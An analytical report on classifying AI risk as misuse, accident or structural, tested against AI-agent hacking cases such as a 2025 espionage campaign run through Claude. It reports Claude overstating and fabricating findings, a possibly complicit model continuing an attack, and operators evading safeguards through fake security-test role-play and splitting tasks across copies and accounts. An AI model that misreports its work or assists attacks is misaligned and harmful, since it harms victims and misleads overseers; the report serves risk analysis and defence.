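# How autonomous AI agents strain the division of AI risk into misuse, accident and structural causes

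## Where the three categories come from and what they assume

One common scheme sorts the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into three categories by cause. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Accident risk comes from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Structural risk comes from the incentives and environments in which people build and use AI, and it would remain much the same if any one party behaved differently. The category affects how officials respond, since they will think of bans and prosecutions for misuse but of testing and better engineering for accidents. The scheme dates from the late 2010s, when "AI" mostly meant face recognition, translation, recommendation engines and experimental self-driving cars. AI agents came into wide use some years later and fit the scheme less well.

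### AI agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to break into a server gets written instructions and still has to carry out the attack. An agent can scan the server, read the result, try a password and try something else if the password fails, all without further human input. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines agents similarly but adds that they pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers released agents at a much faster rate in 2025, and the agents also became more autonomous. By early 2026, the agent software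 OpenClaw and its derivatives had become the fastest-growing open source projects in history.

An agent involves at least three parties. The developer is the organisation that trains the model the agent runs on. The operator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its goal and runs it (other writers say "user" or "deployer"). The target is whoever owns the computers, accounts or money the agent acts on. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a developer tests its own agent. Sometimes another company writes the software that connects the model to its tools.

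Operators and developers can limit an agent in different ways. An operator can set a scope, meaning the targets and actions it has authorised. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious text) on its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban offenders. Several of these safeguards work only while the model runs under the developer's supervision. The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone can run or modify a copy elsewhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

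Neither the developer of a model nor whoever deploys it as an agent can see everything that might go wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an article on the European Union's AI Act, points out that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once the model is in a particular agent architecture, with particular tools and in a particular environment. Some of the work of managing risk therefore falls to the deployer. Other protections belong with the model, because stopping it from producing prohibited content is more reliable than asking every downstream company to build its own overlapping filter. The article also warns that software providers have at times shifted risk management onto end-users who had little practical control over the risks.

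### The last step in the causal chain

In 2019 the structural category was not yet established. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) observed that dividing AI risk into misuse and accident had become a prevailing approach in the field, and argued that this division missed a great deal. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Their examples of misuse were deepfakes (synthetic video or audio realistic enough to pass as genuine) and drones used as mobile bombs. Their main example of an accident was a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings.

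Each category had its own group of experts and its own remedies. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing AI research before publication, to keep powerful capabilities from unethical people. People worried about accidents tried to make systems interpretable, so that humans would have some insight into what an algorithm was doing, and robust, so that a new situation would not make them fail catastrophically.

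Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the misuse and accident categories both tend to direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, to the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Policy then concentrates on the same step, with ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. Often the chain is much longer and offers more places to intervene. They give the example of the European railways, which on a prominent reading of the First World War contributed to its outbreak and scope because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but their argument only requires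 that the example be possible.

They added a structural perspective to the two older ones, and it runs in two directions. One is the effect of AI on the environment in which people make decisions. For instance, AI might help one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state, no longer sure it could retaliate after an attack, would come under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and any resulting war might not involve an AI system.

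Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the other direction, the effect of the environment on AI, with the early 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system, the kind of technical fault that the accident category directs attention to. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their vehicle look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped. But career pressure inside the company and market pressure outside it had also raised the risk, and technical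 work would not remove either. Legislatures and courts can change such pressures within a country through regulation and liability, but no authority can do the same between countries.

### From counterfactuals to three questions

Each perspective has what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call an implicit policy counterfactual, a claim about which change would have made the harm less likely. Under misuse, the change is to a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access. Under accident, it is to an engineer's patience, competence or caution. Both assume that one actor could have significantly reduced the risk by behaving differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations such a change would leave the level of risk basically the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

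Rephrased as questions, these counterfactuals can serve as a test for particular incidents. The rephrasing is this report's, not Zwetsloot and Dafoe's.

1. Did a human want the harm?
2. Did the system behave as its operator intended, and as its developer intended?
3. Would changing one party's behaviour have removed most of the risk?

The scheme is easy to apply when intent, system behavior and the means of prevention all point to the same category. In a plain case of misuse, somebody wanted the harm, the system helped that person cause it, and stopping that person would have dealt with most of the problem. In a plain accident, nobody wanted the harm, the system did something that neither its operator nor its developer intended, and a more careful engineer could have prevented it. In a plain structural case, there may be no malice and no malfunction, and no single party could have achieved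 much by holding back.

Agents can separate the features that each category groups together. An agent makes a series of choices between the operator's request and the eventual harm, so a malicious goal and an unforeseen action can occur in the same run. The operator and the developer may also want opposite things. An agent that obeys a criminal behaves as its operator intended but presumably not as its developer did, so when we ask whether an agent behaved as intended, we have to consider both the operator's and the developer's intentions.

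The Uber crash is hard to classify even though it involved no agent of the modern kind. Nobody wanted the death, but "unintended behaviour" is an odd description of what the car did, because with its emergency brake off it behaved more or less as its engineers had set it up to. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the victim would probably have survived if the engineers had left the brake on, so it looks very much as if different conduct by one party would have been enough to prevent the death. The case is still structural in an important sense, because other engineers with the same chief executive and the same competitors would have faced the same temptation, whether over the brake or something else. The words "most of the risk" are there because a change in one person's conduct can prevent an event and leave the risk of similar events almost unchanged.

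The answer also depends on how large a "party" is. At Uber, one engineer's caution might have made little difference, whereas a different attitude across the whole company would have made much more. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that no single actor can ensure reliability, security and trustworthiness. If that is right, the third answer will often be no. But this is a general principle from a consensus document, so it doesn't settle the answer for any given incident.

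### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

Other critics objected to what the two older headings, accident and misuse, imply about blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) discussed existential risk ("x-risk"), here chiefly the risk that AI causes human extinction. He thinks the large majority of this risk is structural, like climate change. Without regulation, he expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and negligently, as they would any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders. He argued that calling the result an accident absolves the people who researched, developed or deployed the system, some of whom almost certainly knew better. He also objected that "misuse" suggests a supervillain. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal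 benefit. He later clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two words as a dichotomy, and less to the words themselves.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under Krueger's post that "accident" seems to him to assign blame when people are talking about deploying a product. The 737 MAX crashes were accidents, he wrote, and people blame Boeing for them. "Structural" sounds to him as though no specific person or organisation was at fault. He agreed that "accident" does suggest blamelessness in situations unrelated to deploying a technology. Krueger called this a good point and said he worried that, without the structural framing, people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution.

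Steven Byrnes agreed with Shah about the language. He noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned lots of blame in its report. He also defended the underlying distinction between a system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. But he dropped the claim that every AI risk is either misuse or accident. If two countries each used a powerful AI to try to win a war and humanity died in the crossfire, Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse, and neither AI would have done anything its designers had not intended.

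Two more replies address mixed cases. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as describing a category between the existing two, for events that are negligent but unintended. Rob Bensinger proposed a rule for cases with features of both: what a person wanted to do with an AI does not matter if he is completely unable to achieve it. If someone tries to become a dictator with the help of AI and fails to control it, the case therefore belongs under accident. The rule is sensible for his example, but it does not settle how to classify a case in which an agent achieves what its operator wanted and does other damage along the way.

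Much of this exchange is about the connotations of "accident", and on that point Shah and Byrnes have the stronger case, since aviation and nuclear engineering have long used the word without excusing anyone. One part of Krueger's complaint still stands, because blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and neither "misuse" nor "accident" indicates that.

### Structure as a perspective

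Krueger recommended the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* as a primer, which draws largely on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work. Jess Whittlestone and her co-author had noticed people using "structural risk" for several different ideas, and were themselves confused about what the term covered. The post treats structure primarily as a perspective one can take on any risk, and only secondarily as a kind of risk. A harm that looks structural from this perspective may also be an accident or a case of misuse.

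On this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, but one can ask how important structural causes are for a given risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. The post lists the Uber crash both as a structural problem, because it involved a dangerous trade-off between safety and performance, and as an accident involving some incompetence. Another of its examples is closer to the problem of malicious operators. Researchers release language models because their careers and reputations depend on publication, the models spread, and someone maliciously uses them to produce misinformation in bulk.

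A commenter objected to the word "accident" even for the Uber case, since the engineers must have realised that the car would be less safe and had put looking good ahead of safety. The author largely agreed, and in later comments preferred a simpler formula: things go wrong because of malicious intent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. Sorting harms by which of these is "mostly" to blame seemed unclear and rather unnecessary. The same comment thread has a finer scale, from law, for what people knew:

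- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the harm was a known side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew that there was a chance of the harm.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known of that chance.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

The Uber engineers would probably count as reckless or negligent on this scale, depending on what they realised when they turned the brake off. The scale supplies what Krueger found missing, but it measures a human state of mind, not whether the system did what anyone intended.

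If structure is treated as a perspective, it applies to nearly every case, because nearly every harm has some incentive behind it. A regulator therefore cannot decide who ought to act by using this perspective alone. Anyone who wants to allocate duties needs firmer definitions.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

Google DeepMind offered such definitions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the company plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first author is the same Rohin Shah, and Dafoe is a co-author. They use AGI to mean AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group harms by the measures that would prevent them, so they look at features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent.

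| Area | Definition | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the AI system to take harmful actions, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A system helps a hacker to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A system gives convincing answers that it knows to be incorrect |
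| Mistakes | The AI system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would | The real world is complex | An agent in charge of a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it | Incentives and culture | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, and humanity gradually loses control |

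The old accident category is now two areas, divided by whether the system "knew" it was causing harm. Google DeepMind (2025) still called the area of mistakes "accidents" in its public announcement of the work. The structural area turns the 2019 counterfactual, which had been a way of looking at any risk, into a condition that a harm must meet to count as structural.

Shah and colleagues use the word "know" very broadly, and much depends on it. In their precise definition, behaviour is misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and which must therefore be present in the system or in its training process. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal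 activity, to predict it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If a system makes a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral and has not said so, that is a mistake. If a system for judging loan applications marks down members of a minority, that can be misalignment even if the system is not scheming.

An investigator may therefore need access to the model's internals or training data to tell misalignment from a mistake. The developer has that access, but the target of an attack generally does not, and neither does the operator of a model that runs on the developer's servers.

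A "short sequence" is one short enough for the wider social and technical context to stay roughly constant, so an agent's actions can qualify even if there are a great many of them. A night's work on one network presumably would. Shah and colleagues expect the potential harm from mistakes to grow as systems become more agentic, but they think a mistake alone is relatively unlikely to cause severe harm, because defences against adversaries should also stop mistakes.

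Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of their plan, the latter partly because a developer can do little about risks that call for new norms or institutions. The plan is largely a list of tasks for developers. Against misuse, a developer should test for dangerous capabilities and, if it finds them, restrict access, monitor use and protect the model's parameters from theft. Against misalignment, it should train the model under good oversight and then guard against the model anyway, much as a company guards against an untrustworthy employee. Shah and colleagues concede that if only some developers take the precautions against misuse, an adversary can switch to a less secure system. By the test of changing one party's behaviour, misuse is therefore partly structural too.

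They state that the four areas are "not a categorization", since they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and many concrete scenarios will mix them. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its parameters, though a more ordinary case, an agent that attacks on instruction, can raise the same difficulty. They also divide loss of control over AI among three of the areas. It counts as misuse when somebody brings it about on purpose, as misalignment when the system escapes control without anyone intending it, and as a structural risk when society gradually surrenders control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three headings, misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy), with the same caveat that they are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive".

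For mixtures, Shah and colleagues expect combining the measures from each area involved to be productive, but they leave open whether some combinations need measures of their own. Simply adding measures together may not always work. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want can also do it for people with terrible aims. Their argument concerns future AGI, and they hold that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until such methods exist, they look to robustness, techniques for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance.

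## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

In September 2025 hackers were using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to break into companies and government agencies. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report published that November. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack at scale in which AI did most of the work without human intervention. In a case it had described earlier that year as "vibe hacking", people still directed the work closely.

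### Who did what

The operators had built an attack framework, software that connects a model to hacking tools and runs the stages of an intrusion. It used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets Claude write and run programs, and connected to the hacking tools through an open standard for linking models to other software. The tools were mostly open source, and security testers use them too. After an operator specified a target, the framework broke the job into small tasks, gave them to separate copies of Claude, collected the results and used them to choose the next tasks.

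| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and gave Claude a cover story |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued the systems of several targets in parallel | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding weaknesses | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the login details and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
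| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take out |
| Record-keeping | Documented the whole attack | Probably handed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic gave rough times for two of these stages. Finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of a human operator's. Extracting a database took two to six hours of Claude's work and five to twenty minutes of an operator's. In a shorter web post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. So the operators set the goal and held a veto at a few points. Between those points, Claude chose most of the steps, such as which systems to examine and where to try each stolen password.

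Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it reported "critical discoveries" that were public information. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regarded as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How good the evidence is

The best-known number from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it isn't entirely clear what this is a percentage of. In its report, Anthropic inferred the figure from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and put the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described it a little differently under oath in December 2025. His written statement, printed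 in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives the figure as a share of the campaign's tasks, and the remainder are tasks in which people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. Shares of tasks, effort and time can all differ. Measured by time, the human share in Anthropic's two examples is between 1 and 14 per cent.

All of these versions leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that humans did this work and that it was the hardest part of the whole system. The 80 to 90 per cent figure therefore describes running an attack once the framework exists. Klein and Graham also gave a more intuitive estimate, that one operator with Claude could do the work of a team of about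 ten.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, which helps those firms and labs but doesn't let anyone else check Anthropic's account. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had to step in. Anthropic's estimate of four to six decisions partly answers the last point. TechRadar's *Experts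 cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic.

Anthropic originally claimed in its web post that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but a day later it corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The correction matters because Anthropic relied on speed as proof of autonomy. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so something was automated. But an ordinary script can send requests that quickly too, so speed alone doesn't show whether the script or the model was making the choices. The description of what Claude did at each stage is better evidence of that, but it is based on logs that only Anthropic has seen.

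Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house, and she suggested that they wanted to be seen. This is possible, but the group also routed its traffic through a private network that hid where it came from, which seems inconsistent with that motive. Anthropic bases its attribution on technical evidence from that network, the choice of targets and the operators' working habits, which included keeping Chinese office hours, stopping for lunch and taking Chinese national holidays off.

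Anthropic has an interest in its models looking capable, and no one has published an independent check of its account. But the account includes unflattering details, such as Claude's fabrications and the failure of the company's safeguards to stop the first intrusions. The critics and the company also disagree less than the headlines suggested. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that human hackers monitored the agents' work. The classification depends on people having set the goals and approved the major moves while the model worked out much of the work in between, which would still be true if the model's share of the work were 60 per cent.

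### Applying the three questions

The campaign's human operators wanted the harm. They picked the victims and wanted their data. *Regulating AI Agents* therefore classes the campaign as misuse and treats it as its main current example of malicious actors deploying agents.

Claude mostly behaved as the operators intended, but not as its developer, Anthropic, intended. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, and its usage policy prohibited what the operators were doing. Neither party wanted Claude's fabrications, which are the nearest thing in the case to an ordinary malfunction. As far as anyone knows, they slowed the attackers down. The accident category covers malfunctions that cause harm, so it has no obvious place for one that partly protected the victims.

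Changing the behaviour of one party, GTG-1002, would have prevented this campaign but done much less to reduce the risk of similar ones. The group used no fundamentally new techniques, and Graham warned that many models already available could soon be able to conduct such an attack. If Anthropic had been stricter, the group might have switched to another company's model or a model of its own. Misuse is still the best single label for the case, but it leaves out this structural side.

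### Whether the operators deceived the model

The campaign is misuse under Google DeepMind's definitions, because users intentionally instructed a model to do harm against its developer's intent. Whether it is also a mistake or misalignment depends on whether Claude "knew" it was causing harm.

The operators got past Claude's training partly through role-play, claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the intrusions as defensive testing. This was plausible because companies do hire people to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and those testers would ask for many of the same things. The framework also kept the tasks small, so a copy of Claude asked to check some login details would see a routine technical job and little sign of the larger operation. If the deception held throughout, Claude caused harm without realising it, and the case is misuse plus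 a mistake in DeepMind's terms.

There are reasons to doubt that the deception held throughout the campaign. Graham testified without qualification to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers deceived the model into believing the tasks were ethical security tests, but in one passage of his written statement he said they deceived it "in some instances". Anthropic's own report is also in some tension with itself. It describes Claude as working without access to the broader malicious context, but also as keeping its operational context across sessions that spanned several days. In the report's example of a data theft, Claude created a hidden account for later access, extracted password data, and sorted what it had taken by intelligence value. An honest tester might do the first two to show that they were possible, but it is harder to see why a company testing its own defences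 would want its data sorted that way.

If some copy of Claude recognised a real attack and carried on, it would have knowingly caused harm that its developer did not intend, and the case would meet the definitions of both misuse and misalignment. This would be true even if Claude had no aim of its own and only pursued the operator's, because DeepMind's definition of misalignment depends on the developer's intent.

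The definition sets a low bar for "knowing", which includes information that the system holds but cannot put into words. A transcript in which Claude refers to an authorised test would not settle the question, because its internal activity might still have represented the test as fake. Anthropic has the model and the logs and could investigate this, but its report contains no such analysis. The answer may also differ between copies. A copy that scanned one server had little evidence of the deception, but one that sorted stolen files had much more, so the same campaign could include many mistakes and some misalignment.

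Whether Claude was deceived or recognised the attack matters because the remedies differ. If it was deceived, more training in refusing attacks would have helped only a little, since it did not recognise one. It would have needed better information from a source other than the operators, who had supplied the false story. An independent check that the network's owner had agreed to the test would be more useful. If Claude recognised the attack and continued, it already had the information it needed and the fault lay in how it acted. The developer would then need to change the training and monitor the model as well as the customer.

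### A better tool, or an accomplice

A sceptic could say that this analysis overcomplicates what was ordinary misuse of a better tool. Humans built the framework, chose the victims and approved each escalation, and the campaign used tools that hackers have had for years. A network scanner also takes thousands of steps that nobody chose one by one, and no one asks whether the scanner was misaligned.

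The objection is right about blame. The operators are as guilty as if they had used a scanner, however many steps they delegated. A crime boss who says what to steal and leaves the details to others is likewise guilty of the theft.

But the crime boss delegates to people, and GTG-1002 did something similar in one respect, because its operators had to talk Claude into taking part, which nobody has to do with a scanner. A human accomplice is a closer comparison than a tool, and there are at least two kinds of accomplice. Suppose a burglar calls a locksmith and claims to be locked out of his own house. If she believes him and opens the door, we blame the burglar, and we might suggest that she ask for proof of address next time. If she instead goes inside, sees photographs of a family that is plainly not his, understands what is happening and opens the safe anyway, the burglar is no less guilty,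 but she has also done wrong and her employer has to answer for her conduct.

Claude differs from the locksmith in ways that mostly shift responsibility towards the developer. The threat of punishment may deter a locksmith from willingly helping, but nobody can usefully fine or imprison a model, so the company that trained it has to take on the responsibility we would have placed on the accomplice. A locksmith who spent several days in the same house would also notice a lot, whereas the framework could give each copy of Claude just one small task. And if Anthropic's estimate is right, the model replaced about ten people, any of whom could have refused, objected or told someone. Hackers employed by a government may rarely do this, but the attackers no longer had to worry about it.

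Calling Claude a tool therefore overlooks its role in prevention. Claude's training to refuse was one of the safeguards, and the attack depended on its failure. A classification that records only the operators' malice omits this failure, although it is one of the few parts of the incident that a developer can directly fix.

### What only Anthropic could see

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that parties in the AI supply chain differ in their ability to address misuse. In this campaign the differences were large. Each target could at best see what was happening in its own network, and the developers of the open source tools saw none of the activity. The operators could see the whole campaign, but they were the attackers. Anthropic received the requests sent to Claude for all of the roughly 30 targets and could connect them.

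Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. According to Graham's testimony, one of the company's automated detection systems raised an alert, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical traces with other AI developers. There was so much data that the investigators used Claude to help analyse it. Only Anthropic could ban the accounts, and it was probably the only party that could have identified the victims to warn.

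Two weeks was still too long for the organisations the group had already entered. Seth Magaziner, a congressman from Rhode Island, asked Graham why it took that long. Graham answered that the attackers had hidden the origin of their traffic, deceived the model, and divided the attack into small components that "individually looked benign". They had also spread the work over many accounts. Magaziner thought that a request for help in finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. But honest security staff make this request all the time, and a filter that blocked it would also stop them from using the model to defend their systems.

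A whole sequence of requests is much more informative than any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as honest testers do. One such request is weak evidence of an attack, because honest testers far outnumber attackers. But suppose one customer makes ten different requests, each of which an attacker is twice as likely to make. If the requests were independent evidence, their ratios would multiply to 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand to one. The steps of a real job are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a safeguard that judges each request separately never combines the ratios, and lets all ten through.

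Splitting an attack into tasks exploits this weakness, and splitting it across many accounts exploits the same weakness in safeguards that monitor one account at a time. A copy of the model that receives only one task is in a similar position to the filter. Someone has to link requests across tasks, accounts and days to put the evidence back together. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early, and started developing new ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts.

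Anthropic could connect the requests because they passed through its own service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would not have received the requests or had any accounts to ban. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter who testified beside Graham, made a related point about models built in China to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He said American companies can add safeguards to their own models and improve them after an attack, but they lose that control once an adversary has equally capable models of its own.

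## Attack agents that choose their own targets

In May 2026 a hacker in the Chinese city of Zhuhai gave an AI agent a task and let it choose its own victims. Human operators had selected the targets of the earlier group GTG-1002, according to Anthropic. The hacker's agent ran mainly on DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name. The case became public because the agent made a mistake. On the operator's command, it started a file server in its home directory, which exposed its whole workspace to the internet, including target lists, scripts and session logs. Unit 42, the threat research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, found and analysed the files.

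### What the agent did on 7 May

Unit 42 recovered one session in detail and found no instruction from the operator after the initial task. This suggests, but does not prove, that the operator gave none.

The agent first targeted Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a published exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and used a search engine for internet-connected systems to find 84 installations. One had the flaw but not the settings the exploit needed. The agent noted that Langflow had few installations and that it could probably exploit none of them, so it looked for a more widespread flaw.

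The agent compared ten families of software by number of installations and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for popular new exploits. It chose n8n, a program for automating workflows, because one of its flaws had the highest possible severity score and the exploit for it had 258 stars, GitHub's version of likes. The search engine listed 647,017 installations of n8n, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones, checked roughly 40 and found three running a vulnerable version. It then reread the exploit and noticed that the attack needed a form that visitors could use without logging in, but all the forms it had found required a login. It scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations without finding a usable form, and the recovered log ends there.

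The operator had more success with manual attacks, taking data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and running commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming notebook. One target was a government body in Malaysia, which the operator returned to over several days. Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets across both methods.

The agent chose its own targets, but not very well. It tried dozens of systems and found none with the settings its exploit needed. A careful human would probably have read the exploit's requirements before counting potential victims. Unit 42 concluded that the autonomous attacks failed by a narrow margin, because targets with weaker settings would have been compromised. That seems a little generous to the agent, since those settings may be uncommon.

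Other agents have done much better. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* described a campaign against PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers, which the security firm GreyNoise had tracked. The attacker ran hundreds of agents, using a DeepSeek model and OpenAI's coding-agent software, Codex. The agents compromised at least 440 installations at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours, and once the wider campaign began, the agents compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The attacker probably also used AI to pick the targets, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. The failures of 7 May are therefore poor evidence that agents in general cannot do this.

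### What Google meant by "without a human in the loop"

In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, said it had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*). On 16 November the group reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a human in the loop, something it had not seen before.

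The evidence was exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server left open to the internet. When a software maker patches a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new code, and the changed lines tend to point to the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw an n-day if the maker has fixed it but some machines still run the old version, and a zero-day if no fix exists yet. The system watched for patches to popular web applications, compared the code before and after, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. It used several models, some through outside providers and some on local machines. According to the Hindustan Times, Google said the system focused on n-days because a model has much less code to read when the patch shows roughly where to look.

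The November claim covers the middle of an attack much better than its beginning or end.

| Stage | What Google found |
|---|---|
| Choosing the kind of victim | Data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites |
| Finding the flaw | The system compared versions of the code without human help |
| Writing the exploit | The system drafted it |
| Launching the attack | The system ran the exploit without asking for approval |
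| Working inside the victim's network | The server held scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing hidden access points |
| Taking data | The server held stolen data, with no established link to a particular exploit by the system |

It is unclear whether exploit_agent gained access to any system. NDTV noted that Google had not tied any exploit by the system to the stolen data. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst in the Google team, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling the case the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate discovery, exploit-writing and exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". That phrase could describe the system's purpose or its results. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* quotes a comment in one of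 the configuration files that labels the system a "pilot". The safer conclusion is that it attacked without human approval and that nobody outside Google knows how often it succeeded, if at all.

The September and November statements may not conflict. CyberInsider understood the September statement to be about zero-days, while exploit_agent works on flaws that the maker has already fixed. The statements were also two months apart, and Google's earlier report described only partly automated scanning and exploitation, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge in the following three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The title of Google's own announcement, *The era of autonomous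 attacks has arrived*, is therefore broader than the finding. The announcement also advertises Google's security products.

### Hijacked models and a free attack kit

An attack agent can search for AI models to run on as well as targets to attack. Symantec's threat researchers captured the full instructions of such an agent in the summer of 2026, using a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent was built to run on other people's models, reached through exposed servers or stolen keys. It could take up to 100,000 actions without human approval and had about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet and stealing databases and passwords. It was also meant to install software that mines cryptocurrency on victims' machines. The decoy did not execute the attacker's tools, so the capture is evidence of what somebody designed and tried to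 run, but gives little evidence of how well it works.

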